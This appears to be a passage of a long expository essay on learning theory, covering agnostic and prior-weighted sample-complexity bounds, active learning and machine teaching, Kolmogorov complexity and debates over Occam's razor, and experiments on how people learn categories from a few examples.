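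Real labels contain mistakes, and often no rule in the class is exactly right. The learner then tries to get within ε of the best available rule's error rate, which theorists call *agnostic* learning. This takes more examples because even a correctly labelled counterexample no longer eliminates a rule, so the learner has to compare error rates. Telling a coin that lands heads 50 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time takes thousands of tosses. The number of examples needed now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For a finite class, *Computational Learning Theory* gives (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²), which raises the 470 examples for the forty-attribute rules to about 2,350.

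Between perfect labels and very noisy ones, the best achievable rate remained uncertain until August 2026, when Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026), constructed a learner that matches the lower bound at every level of noise. Let L be the error of the best rule in the class. Apart from a constant factor, their learner's error exceeds L by at most

√(L × (d + ln(1/δ)) / m) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / m

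If L is zero, the first term vanishes and the rate is the same as in the noise-free case. Coming within 0.01 of the best rule then takes 100 examples for each unit of d + ln(1/δ), ignoring the constant. If L is 0.25, it takes more than 2,500 per unit. The result establishes how the number of examples grows, but the proven constant, 200 million, is too large for planning a data set. Even for a class with a VC dimension of 1 and perfect labels, the result guarantees nothing with fewer than about 1.6 billion examples.

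Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (November 2026), studied the case where the labels are free of noise but follow a rule outside the class. Their learner memorises the labels it has seen and combines them with the best-fitting rule. If any two rules in the class disagree on at most K instances, the number of examples needed again grows as about 1/ε, multiplied by a factor that grows with the cube root of K. For the forty-attribute rules, K is 1.1 trillion and its cube root is about 10,000, so memorising would help only if ε were tiny.

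### Charging each rule according to its prior

All the bounds so far suit a hard bias, because they depend on the class as a whole and give the same number of examples for every rule in it. A soft bias calls for a bound that gives a smaller number for rules the learner favoured in advance.

Take a single rule that someone fixed before seeing any data. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its error on m examples is lower than its true error by more than g is at most e^(−2mg²). The finite-class bound divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the rules. We can divide it according to a prior instead, and allow rule h the share δ × P(h). The shares add up to no more than δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

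true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

where the training error is the fraction of the examples that the rule gets wrong. A hypothesis therefore costs ln(1/P(h)). If all rules have equal priors, this is ln|H| again.

One way to choose a prior is to fix a code for writing rules down and give each b-bit rule a probability of 2^(−b). This version is often called Occam's razor because it gives shorter rules a higher probability. At δ = 0.05, keeping the training error within 0.1 of the true error takes about 500 examples for a 10-bit rule, 3,600 for a 100-bit rule, and 350,000 for a 10,000-bit rule, which is about the length of 200 words of plain text.

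In the forty-attribute example, a soft bias towards short rules greatly reduces the number of examples needed when the correct rule is short, and adds few when it is long. With equal priors, each rule needs about 2,350 examples. Suppose the learner instead gives equal probability to each possible number of conditions, from none to forty, and divides that probability equally among the rules with that number of conditions. A rule with two conditions then needs only about 740 examples, roughly two thirds fewer. A rule with 27 conditions, the most numerous kind, needs about 2,430, which is less than 4 per cent more.

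The prior must be chosen before the examples arrive. Otherwise the learner could give all the probability to whichever rule happened to fit, and the bound would include no penalty for that choice. Any prior chosen in advance will do. Wilson stresses that it need not be true, or even be used in training the model. An unsuitable prior makes the bound loose, but the bound still holds. Someone who had favoured the strange polynomial over f(x) = x from the start would get as good a guarantee for the polynomial as someone with the opposite preference would get for f(x) = x.

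*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea from a single rule to a collection of rules. If 1,024 rules that each take 20 bits to describe all do equally well, the learner can pick one at random. It doesn't need the 10 bits that would specify which one, so the description length in the bound falls from 20 bits to 10. In general, this length is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learner's final distribution over rules has moved from its prior.

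### Guarantees for very flexible models

The difference between the two kinds of bound became important with neural networks. Experimenters have trained convolutional networks, a common design for images, to reproduce completely random labels for their training images. If a class can fit every labelling of m training examples, its VC dimension d is at least m. With d = m, the standard bound that Høgsgaard quotes limits the error to about 4.9, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1. Yet networks of the same kind classify new images well after training on the correct labels.

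According to Wilson, VC bounds penalise a model for every function it could have learned, while the prior-weighted bound penalises it only for the one it did learn. To compute the prior-weighted bound, one trains the network, records its training error, compresses the trained network into as small a file as possible, and uses the file's length in bits to calculate ln(1/P(h)). A network that has memorised random labels will not compress well, because it has to store the labels. Wilson mentions a 2017 study by Dziugaite and Roy that found this pattern on images of handwritten digits. Their bound was informative for networks trained on the real labels but not for networks trained on random ones.

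With 50,000 examples, the formula gives a gap below 1 only for descriptions shorter than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. A network with a million parameters normally takes up about four megabytes, so it would have to be compressed by a factor of more than 200. Such compression is possible. Wilson cites a 2022 result in which Lotfi and colleagues showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Guessing would give an error of 90 per cent.

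The prior-weighted bound is consistent with the lower bound. The counting proofs imply that, for a class that can fit anything, every learner fails on some distribution and category. The prior-weighted bound is useful only when training happens to produce a rule that fits the data and has a short description, and the formula does not explain why training on photographs should produce such a rule.

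### When someone chooses the examples

Everything so far assumes random examples. A learner that can ask questions, or that has a teacher, may need far fewer. In the simplest illustration, instances are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the category contains everything from some unknown threshold upwards. The learner must have an error of at most 0.01.

The learner can place its threshold at the lowest positive example in a random sample. It succeeds if at least one example falls in the strip of width 0.01 just above the true threshold. The probability that all m examples miss that strip is 0.99^m, which drops to 0.05 at about 300 examples.

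If the learner chooses the instances, it can request the label of 0.5, then of the middle of whichever half must contain the threshold, and so on. Seven requests narrow the threshold to an interval of length 1/128. Researchers call this *active learning*. It also works when the learner can only choose from a pool of unlabelled instances. With the method in *Activized Learning* (2011), nine requests are enough to work out the labels of 300 random instances, which the learner can then pass to any ordinary algorithm.

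A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, a negative one just below it and a positive one just above it, no more than 0.01 apart. Two are enough however small the permitted error is. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, make the same comparison at an error of 0.001 and find that the learner needs roughly 1,000 random examples, 10 questions of its own, or 2 examples chosen by a teacher.

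When instances have forty attributes, a learner with one accepted instance can find the rule in forty questions by changing each attribute in turn and asking whether the result still belongs to the category. A teacher can convey a rule with two conditions in four examples. Two accepted instances that agree only on the required attributes show that no other attribute matters. Two rejected instances, one failing only the first condition and the other only the second, show that both conditions are necessary.

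But the learner in this example needed an accepted instance to start from. A rule with forty conditions accepts only one instance in 1.1 trillion, and each "no" before the learner finds it rules out almost none of the possible rules. Choosing one's own examples helps most when each answer can eliminate a large share of the version space. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) gives intervals on a line as a case where answers cannot do this. An interval slightly longer than 0.01 could be in any of about a hundred places, and the learner may have to try most of them.

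A learner that chooses from a pool can make the large saving exactly when the class has a finite *star number*. This is the size of the largest set of instances for which the class contains a base rule and, for each instance in the set, another rule that differs from the base rule on that instance alone. Thresholds have a star number of 2. Intervals have an infinite one, because the base rule can accept nothing while each alternative accepts a single point. The number of labels needed grows with ln(1/ε) if the star number is finite, and at least as fast as 1/ε if it is infinite.

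Wang and Dughmi show that letting a learner make up instances can change this. Suppose a straight line separates exactly one of a hundred points on a circle from the rest. A learner restricted to those points faces the same search as with intervals. If it can also ask about points outside the circle, it can locate the line quickly, because the line extends beyond the circle. In practice, made-up instances cause trouble because a person may be unable to say what an artificial image shows. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) adds that exponential savings typically occur only for relatively simple classes and under favourable noise.

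Questions matter even more to a learner that sees only positive examples, as Valiant's did. Suppose the category is either "everything" or "everything except one instance", and the learner must never accept a wrong instance. It cannot tell from positive examples which instance is missing, or whether one is. Hanneke and colleagues prove that with infinitely many instances no learner can learn this class in Valiant's model, even with questions, although its VC dimension is 1. Questions do help in other cases, though. A learner that can ask them can learn the set of points on one side of a line, which it cannot learn from positive examples alone.

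A teacher's two examples are enough for the threshold even if the learner doesn't know that anyone is helping, because every rule that fits them is accurate. In other cases, a learner that knows it is being taught can need fewer examples. Suppose a player likes temperatures from 15 to 25 degrees, and the teacher gives just those two temperatures as examples of good weather. A learner that knows the teacher has picked the extremes will conclude that the range ends there. A learner that thinks the examples are random has no reason to exclude 14 or 30. Zhu and colleagues describe formal versions of this in which teacher and learner share an order of preference among the hypotheses. That order is an inductive bias, and the teacher can use fewer examples because it knows the order.

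Teaching can go wrong if the teacher has misjudged the learner's bias. Zhu and colleagues consider a teacher who wants to convey a line through the origin with a slope of 2. A learner that uses ordinary least squares needs only one point on the line, such as the value 2 at x = 1. A learner that prefers small slopes would infer a flatter line from the same point. If its penalty on the squared slope has weight 1, the teacher has to show the value 4 at x = 1 for it to learn a slope of 2. Attackers who add misleading examples to a system's training data solve the same kind of problem with a different aim.

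### The limits of the guarantees

PAC bounds cover the worst distribution and the worst category, but ordinary cases can be far easier. If all instances with forty attributes are equally likely, a rule with four or more conditions accepts at most one instance in 16. A learner that rejects everything then has an error of at most about 0.06, and meets the target of 0.1 without any examples. All but about 82,000 of the 12 quintillion rules have at least four conditions. The 470 examples are enough even for distributions in which the difficult instances are common. Low error can also be a misleading measure of success, since a rule that never accepts anything would be useless for finding a rare disease.

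The guarantee depends on the assumption that later cases resemble the examples. Suppose a tennis learner collects all its examples in summer, when every day is warm. The rules "sunny" and "sunny and warm" then make identical predictions on every example, and more summer days will not separate them. The guarantee holds for both rules, but only in summer. In January, when the days are cold, the two rules give opposite answers whenever it is sunny.

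A learner with enough examples may still be unable to find the rule in a reasonable time. Arunachalam and de Wolf mention a class of rules that no ordinary computer can learn efficiently, even when the examples contain enough information, unless it can also factor certain large numbers efficiently. Most experts think ordinary computers can't do this.

Finally, the agnostic and prior-weighted bounds limit the gap between training error and true error, but a rule with a small gap can still have a large true error. Suppose the true category contains the instances whose first two attributes have the same value, and all instances are equally likely. No rule that fixes some attributes and ignores the rest can express this. The best such rule requires both attributes to have one particular value, and it is wrong a quarter of the time. With 2,350 examples, the true error of the learner's rule is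 very likely to be at most 0.1 above its training error. With a million, the two errors would be almost equal, but the true error would still be at least 25 per cent.

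## Whether simplicity is the right bias

The bounds on the number of examples take the hypothesis class or the prior as given, so someone still has to choose it. Occam's razor is the old proposal that, in almost any subject, a learner should favour simple rules among those that fit the examples. If it is right, tennis, photographs and airline delays don't each need their own bias. But the proposal needs a definition of "simple" and a reason to expect simple rules to be correct more often than others.

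### Simplicity as program length

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a definition. Take a string x of binary digits and fix a programming language that can express any computation. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min { length of p : program p prints x }

A short program can print a million 1s, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, extend this measure of simplicity to categories. They look for the shortest program that takes the list of instances as input and outputs the label of each in order. By this measure, the category "the last digit is 1" is simple, even if the instances come in an order that makes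 the labels look random.

Few strings are simple, because there are few short programs. Of all n-bit strings, at most one in 2^(k−1) has a program at least k bits shorter than the string. Each tennis category is a string of 24 binary labels, so fewer than one in 512 of the 16,777,216 categories have a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

Solomonoff turned program length into a prior. Imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x:

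M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Each program's length is counted only up to the bit at which x is complete. A program ten bits shorter comes up 1,024 times as often, so strings with short programs get much more of the probability. To predict the next bit of a sequence, *Solomonoff induction* compares M for the sequence followed by a 1 with M for the sequence followed by a 0.

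There is a limit to how much worse this method can predict than any predictor that a program can describe. Suppose the loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so that a fifty-fifty guess has a loss of one bit. M is in effect a weighted average of all the predictors that a program can describe. If one of them has weight w, M assigns every sequence at least w times the probability that predictor assigns, so M's total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits higher. For a predictor with a 100-bit program, the difference is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence.

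### An escape from no-free-lunch

Lattimore and Hutter replace the equal weights of the no-free-lunch theorems with Solomonoff's prior and prove that some learner then does better than chance on average.

Suppose the learner knows the labels of all but a few instances, and every known label is "in". The rule "everything is in" has a short program however many instances there are, so it keeps a fixed share of the prior. A rule with exceptions among the unseen instances needs more bits to specify where they are as the number of instances grows, so its share shrinks towards zero. A learner that guesses "in" is therefore probably right. When the known labels are mixed, the learner can at least match chance, so its expected error overall is slightly below one half. The whole gain comes from the rule "everything is in", and Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

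They prove a more useful result for a learner that adopts the simplest labelling consistent with its examples. If the examples are a small random share of the instances, and the list of instances is itself simple, the error is at most about 2K/m, where K is the category's complexity in bits and m is the number of examples. For a 50-bit category, 1,000 examples would bring the error down to at most about 10 per cent. The full formula has extra constants of roughly 100 to 500 bits each, which raise the number of examples needed into the thousands.

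The sample also has to be broad. Of the sixteen four-digit binary strings, the first eight in numerical order all start with 0. If the category is "starts with 1" and the learner sees only those eight, the simplest rule that fits them is to reject every string, so the learner gets the other eight wrong.

These proofs assume that categories with short programs are common, rather than that all categories are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter call this bias universal because it doesn't favour one kind of structure over another. Experiments are needed to find out whether real categories tend to have short programs.

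### How compressible real data are

No program can compute K in general, but any successful compression gives an upper limit on it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained classifiers to compress the labels of real data sets. If a classifier gives a probability for every label, a standard coding method can store the labels in

−(the sum of log₂ of the probability given to each correct label) + 2 bits

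Decoding the labels also requires the classifier, so its compressed size counts too. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and writing out their labels directly takes about 166,000 bits. Convolutional networks compressed these labels, and those of a related set with a hundred categories, to far fewer bits than writing them out directly would take. Plain networks did the same for most of a group of tabular data sets, which hold rows of attributes like a spreadsheet. If the labels were random, compressing them by even 100 bits would succeed less than once in 10^29 attempts.

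Hardly anyone thought that real labels were random, so a more informative experiment tested whether very different data sets share a kind of structure. Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one attribute per pixel, and trained convolutional networks on the images. These networks are designed for pictures, in which neighbouring pixels belong together. The columns of a table have no such arrangement, but the networks still classified new rows well. A prior-weighted bound on their error, calculated from their compressed size, came close to the measured error, so a preference for short descriptions was enough to account for most of their success. However, data sets tend to enter public collections because somebody found their labels predictable, so these collections may be more compressible than the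 world in general.

### Whether networks prefer simple answers

Compressible data help a learner only if it has a bias towards compressible patterns. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for this bias. They generated number sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest formula. GPT-3's probability for a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, much as it does under Solomonoff's prior. The bias towards simple sequences was stronger in the largest version of GPT-3 than in the small ones.

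GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so the team also tested GPT-2 networks with random weights. Each network produced a string of ten symbols of two kinds. The team measured a string's complexity as the length of its shortest repeating block, which is 1 for 0000000000 and 2 for 0101010101. Coin tosses would produce a string of complexity 1 once in 512 attempts on average. The untrained networks strongly favoured low-complexity strings, and trained ones did so even more. In a further test with 100,000 strings of length 100 from each source, both kinds of network again produced simpler strings on average than chance would. This measure captures only repetition, a narrow kind of simplicity, so it rates the binary digits of pi as complex even though a short program can print them.

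Mingard and colleagues (2025) used a broader measure in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, whose design Sterkenburg (2026) describes in *Solomonoff Induction*. They drew networks' weights at random and measured how often the networks computed each Boolean function, a rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs there are 2^128 such functions, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a learner without a bias would give them all the same probability. In the networks, the probability of a function f roughly followed 2^(−C(f)), where C(f) is an estimate of its complexity from Lempel–Ziv compression, a common file-compression method. By that formula, a function that is ten bits simpler turns up about a thousand times as often. The pattern was the same for different ways of drawing the weights, and other measures of complexity gave similar results.

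A 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues, which Ebtekar and colleagues cite, partly explains such a preference. It shows that functions a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings, so randomly drawn weights tend to produce one of these functions. It is not yet clear whether the same is true of every function that a short program can compute.

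### "Simple" in which language?

Program length depends on the programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits the difference. An interpreter lets a program written in one language run in another, so changing the language alters complexities by at most a constant. The constant hardly matters for very long sequences, but with few examples it can determine which hypothesis counts as simplest.

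In ordinary programming languages, the strange polynomial that agrees with f(x) = x at 4, 8 and 11 has a longer program than f(x) = x does. But we could define a new language in which any program that starts with 0 prints the values of the strange polynomial, and any program that starts with 1 runs the rest in the old language. The new language can still express every computation, and each old program becomes only one bit longer. Yet the strange polynomial now has a complexity of one bit and at least half of the prior. After the same three examples, a learner that uses this language predicts the label 9 for 0. If the truth is f(x) = x, the learner needs a fourth example to rule out the strange polynomial. Rejecting the language as contrived would rely on the same sense of what is natural that program length was meant to replace.

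Any preference among rules can be described as a preference for short ones because, as Ebtekar and colleagues note, every prior P corresponds to a code in which a rule h takes about log₂(1/P(h)) bits. For example, if a tennis learner gives half its prior to "days 1 and 2 and no others", that rule takes one bit in the corresponding code. Ordinary intuitions about simplicity also conflict. Low-degree polynomials seem simple, and so does rounding down to the nearest ten, but low-degree polynomials fit the rounding function very badly.

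Even with an agreed language, Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction supports Occam's razor. The guarantee on total loss requires only that every predictor in the average has some positive weight. It is tighter for predictors with more weight, whichever ones they are, and the proof gives no reason to favour short programs. Probability can't be spread evenly over an infinite list, so a prior that covers infinitely many rules has to favour some of them, but the mathematics doesn't determine which.

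Solomonoff induction also cannot run on any computer. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by always choosing a bit the program gives a probability of one half or less. Since the program is computable, so is the sequence, and the program never learns it. Solomonoff's method eventually succeeds on every computable sequence, so no program can carry it out.

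Its defenders call it a gold standard that real methods can approach as computing power grows. Sterkenburg replies that every computable method already counts as an approximation, because someone can always design a language that puts that method first. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable method, and no approximation has the universal success that made the ideal attractive. He considers the networks' preference for simple Boolean functions interesting and possibly significant, but only as a starting point. This bias resembles one type of compression, and researchers still have to find out which problems suit it.

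### What learning theory justifies

A companion paper, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026), defends a more modest preference for simplicity, with an argument that does not assume the world is simple. Anyone who wants the error on the examples to be a reliable guide to the true error must either choose a class with a small VC dimension, or order a series of classes from smaller to larger and accept a few more errors on the examples in return for a rule from a smaller class.

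The error guarantee depends on how the user arranges the classes. Sterkenburg compares a learner that searches all quadratic boundaries with one that considers straight lines first. In his example, the lines have a VC dimension one lower, which takes 1 off the numerator in the error bound, while considering two classes adds ln 2, or about 0.69. The learner that considers lines first therefore has a slightly better guarantee if the best boundary is straight, and a slightly worse one if it is not. The user can only judge which is more likely from knowledge of the problem.

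Both versions of the argument are about classes of rules. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that recent explanations of neural networks have shifted to the simplicity of individual rules without a theorem to support this. Networks that can memorise random labels still do well on real ones, and a popular explanation is that training selects the simplest rule that fits, meaning the smoothest, the one with the smallest weights or the one with the shortest program. But a small class of complicated rules has the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but form a class with infinite VC dimension.

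Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the prior-weighted bound, which is looser for longer rules, does not by itself justify a bias towards simplicity. The bound is tight only when the rules that fit the data are short under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem. Saying that the world is simple doesn't help much either, if the main evidence for this is the success it is supposed to explain. Their more promising suggestion is that people make data simple by the way they select, sort and label it.

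### Tasks that suit a different bias

If the same preference suited every task, changing it should rarely help. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing the activation function, the small calculation that each unit of a network applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Earlier work had traced much of the networks' preference for simple functions to ReLU.

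In one study, researchers learned the activation function from data. They represented it as about 50 points joined by straight lines, then repeatedly trained a new network with it, measured the network's error on held-out data and adjusted the points. On four standard small-image datasets, the learned functions barely improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smoother variant already in wide use.

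On the same images, however, learned activations were clearly better when the network had to output the category's number as a quantity, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten options. The networks that used them also computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between data sets. Learned activations could also remove the long delay between memorising and generalising that networks show on some arithmetic-like tasks.

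Teney and colleagues measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along a path between two data points. This measure is very different from program length. The rule "the shop is closed on Sundays" can be written as a short program, but its output changes abruptly from Saturday to Sunday. The experiments are therefore evidence against a universal preference for smooth functions, but they don't show whether a preference for short programs is a good one. They are also consistent with the finding that image networks can learn from tables, because a bias can work tolerably in many domains without being the best in each. On one image collection, networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy, so this measure can't capture everything that matters about a bias.

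### From simple to accessible

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that "simple" has no absolute meaning. They agree with Goldblum and colleagues that real data and networks share low complexity, but ask relative to what, and why. Justifying the bias by its past success would only repeat the problem of learning a bias from earlier tasks. They propose favouring rules that are *accessible* from the information a learner already has, which they call its information vantage point.

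The text of *Hamlet* illustrates the idea. Someone with no resources needs the full text to specify it. Someone with decompression software needs only a compressed file, someone with internet access a one-line command, and someone who knows the play just the words "Text of Hamlet". In the formal version, q stands for all the information available to the learner, and the prior is Solomonoff's, except that programs may look things up in q. Let p be the code of some rival predictor. Up to a constant, the theorem is:

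total cost of the learner − total cost of the rival ≤ KM(x | q) − KM(x | p, q)

KM(x | q) is the complexity of the data x for someone who can consult q, calculated as the logarithm of 1 over the prior probability of x. The right-hand side is the number of bits the rival's code would save in describing the data. A rival can therefore win by a wide margin only if its code already contains information about the data that the learner lacks. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information.

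This gives a reason to prefer f(x) = x to the strange polynomial. It is easy to write a predictor that settles on f(x) = x after seeing only that 4 has the label 4. A predictor that settled on the strange polynomial before seeing all three examples would need code that already contained equivalent information. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar argument about evolution. In their toy model, evolution could not start without an initial bias. In real chemistry, they suggest, molecules form simple computing circuits more often than complicated ones, so the first population was never uniform. Later generations inherited a more informed bias.

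The theorem guarantees only that no realistic alternative would predict much better, not that the predictions will be accurate. It also ignores computing time, and the ideal learner it describes is incomputable. It is therefore of little use for judging what a learner with a fixed amount of computation can do with ten examples, where both computing time and the constant in the theorem may matter a great deal.

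### A bias for each problem

Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the search for a universal bias to an assumption they also find in Hume, that induction must rest on some general principle about the world. Drawing on philosophers who reject this view, they argue that each application can have its own assumptions, which the user supplies by choosing the hypothesis class. Relative to that class, picking the rule with the fewest errors on the examples is better than picking the one with the most, though neither method can find a good rule if the class contains none.

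This justifies the method and leaves the choice of class to whoever knows the problem. It works well for a biologist recognising sea bass in underwater photographs who knows that size and brightness are informative. It is less satisfying for a general-purpose AI model, since nobody picks a new class for each question users ask.

Part of the choice of bias can be automated. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone used 20,000 validation examples to pick the best of 100 million models, the chosen model's validation error would be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error, with more than 99 per cent confidence. They also combined a small image network, which did better on small data sets, with a large one, which did better on large data sets, and penalised reliance on the large one. The combination did well on both small and large data sets. But a learner with only five labelled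 examples cannot run a search that needs thousands, so it must already have a suitable bias.

### What evidence could settle

Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Sterkenburg that every learner needs a bias and that "simple" means nothing until someone specifies a language. They disagree about whether a general theory can help in choosing a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues think it can, because a system that faces arbitrary tasks needs a general-purpose prior, and universal induction describes the best one. Sterkenburg thinks an ideal that every method approximates gives no guidance, so the useful work is to find out what a particular learner assumes and where those assumptions hold. Sterkenburg's position looks stronger when examples are scarce, because the choice of language then matters most. However, the appeal to accessible information narrows that choice, since a learner cannot decide what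 it already knows.

More data will not resolve this dispute unless someone first fixes a language and a computing budget and derives predictions that could fail. Other parts can be tested now. Researchers could measure how far labels compress in data not selected for predictability, and compare the same data before and after people clean and sort it. They could also vary a network's bias, as Teney and colleagues did, and record how many examples it needs to reach a given accuracy.

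## Experiments on how people learn categories from a few examples

People can often learn a category from one to four examples, even when they see no examples of what falls outside it. The counting proofs imply that people need strong biases to do this, but do not identify those biases. Psychologists try to identify them by giving people a few examples and recording how far they generalise.

### The number game

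In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to judge which numbers from 1 to 100 a computer program accepts. For each puzzle, they saw either one accepted number, such as 16, or four, and then rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 test numbers.

After seeing only 16, participants gave most numbers similar ratings. They rated numbers that had something in common with 16 slightly higher, so 8 got a higher rating than 9, and 17 a higher rating than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near one and all other numbers near zero. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they rated numbers by how close they were to the examples. Ratings fell below one half for numbers more than two or three below 16 or above 23.

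"Even numbers" and "numbers below 80" fit 16, 8, 2 and 64 just as well as "powers of two" does. Tenenbaum's explanation is that people take the examples to be random members of the category. If the program accepted all even numbers, four random members would be unlikely to all be powers of two. The *size principle* makes this exact. If a hypothesis h contains |h| numbers, and all the examples belong to it, the probability of drawing a particular series X of n examples is

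P(X | h) = (1 / |h|)^n

If any example falls outside h, the probability is zero.

There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, and 50 even numbers up to 100. The example 16 has a probability of 1/6 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even numbers", a ratio of about 8 to 1. After all four examples the ratio is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1, before taking priors into account. In the tennis example, somebody picked the days without regard to the rule, so the surviving hypotheses kept their prior proportions. But when the examples are drawn from the category, each one also counts against the larger hypotheses, even when it is consistent with them.

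The same formula explains the gradual ratings after 16, 23, 19 and 20. The range from 16 to 23 contains eight numbers and the range from 15 to 24 contains ten, so four examples favour the narrower range by only 2.4 to 1. Many ranges remain plausible, and some of them include numbers just outside the examples. The number of examples people need therefore depends on how closely the rival hypotheses overlap. Tenenbaum reports that in a related task, where the categories were rectangles in a space of continuous measurements, generalisation took about 50 examples to settle on the narrowest rule.

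The size principle still needs a prior. The hypothesis "only 2, 8, 16 and 64" has four members, so the four examples favour it over "powers of two" by about 5 to 1. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, note that if every possible category had the same prior, the best hypothesis would always be the list of examples seen, which is a lookup table. Tenenbaum's model of his participants uses only 5,083 of the roughly 10^30 possible sets of numbers. They are every unbroken range and 33 arithmetical sets, such as the primes, the squares and the multiples of small numbers.

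The model averages the predictions of all these hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. It accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74 per cent without the size principle and 47 per cent for a version that used only the smallest hypothesis that fitted the examples. But eight people is a small sample, and Tenenbaum chose the hypotheses and left two numbers in the prior adjustable. The fit is good evidence that a bias of this kind is enough to produce the ratings, but weaker evidence that people have these particular hypotheses in mind.

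### One Dalmatian or three

Anyone who hears a new word has a similar problem. If an adult points to a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Two more Dalmatians would fit all three meanings, so a learner that only eliminates hypotheses would gain nothing from them. But if "fep" meant "dog", three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence. By the size principle, the learner should favour the narrowest meaning, Dalmatians.

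Xu and Tenenbaum tested this on 22 students. The students helped Mr Frog, a puppet who spoke another language, find the other "feps" among 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. On some trials they saw one example of the new word, and on others three. Xu and Tenenbaum then ran two versions with toys, each with 36 children aged three and four. The table shows the percentage of possible matches people chose. Its examples are dogs, but the figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

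| Participants | Examples | Same breed | Other dogs | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | One dog | 96 | 76 | 9 |
| Adults | Three dogs of one breed | 95 | 16 | 1 |
| Children, first version | One dog | 85 | 31 | 3 |
| Children, first version | Three dogs of one breed | 83 | 13 | 3 |
| Children, second version | One dog, named three times | 96 | 40 | 17 |
| Children, second version | Three dogs of one breed | 94 | 6 | 0 |

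More varied examples led to broader categories. Adults who saw three dogs of different breeds chose 91 per cent of the other dogs and 4 per cent of the other animals. Those who saw three different animals chose 87 per cent of the other animals.

The children's first results were noisy, perhaps because searching through 24 toys was too demanding. In the second version, the experimenter held up ten toys in turn and asked about each one. When she gave a child only one example, she named it three times, so that all the children heard the word equally often. Children who saw three examples still generalised more narrowly than those who saw one, so the number of objects mattered, not just how often they heard the word. A learner that only tracks which features go with which word would not show this difference, because every fep in both groups was both a dog and a member of one breed.

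After a single example, the adults chose 76 per cent of the other dogs, but the children chose at most 40 per cent. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people acquire this preference for everyday categories such as "dog" as they learn how others use words.

### Order and timing

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, suggested instead that when people see three similar pictures side by side, they compare them and notice the details they share. This could narrow their choices without any reasoning about probability. If so, the effect should disappear when people see the pictures one at a time.

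In their experiments, adults who saw the pictures together repeated Xu and Tenenbaum's result, choosing 48 per cent of the matches at the level of "other dogs" after one example and 11 per cent after three. But when each picture appeared alone for one second, the result was reversed, and adults chose 31 per cent after one example and 53 per cent after three. The size principle predicts that six pictures should narrow people's choices even more, but in a further experiment people chose 52 per cent of these matches after six pictures and 40 per cent after one.

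Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that these experiments had changed the order of the trials as well as the timing, with participants seeing the sets of similar pictures before the single ones. They ran 12 experiments with 50 people each, varying order and timing separately. When the single examples came first, people generalised much more narrowly from three examples than from one, whether the pictures appeared together or in sequence. When the sets of three came first, the difference vanished for pictures shown together and tended to reverse slightly for pictures shown in sequence.

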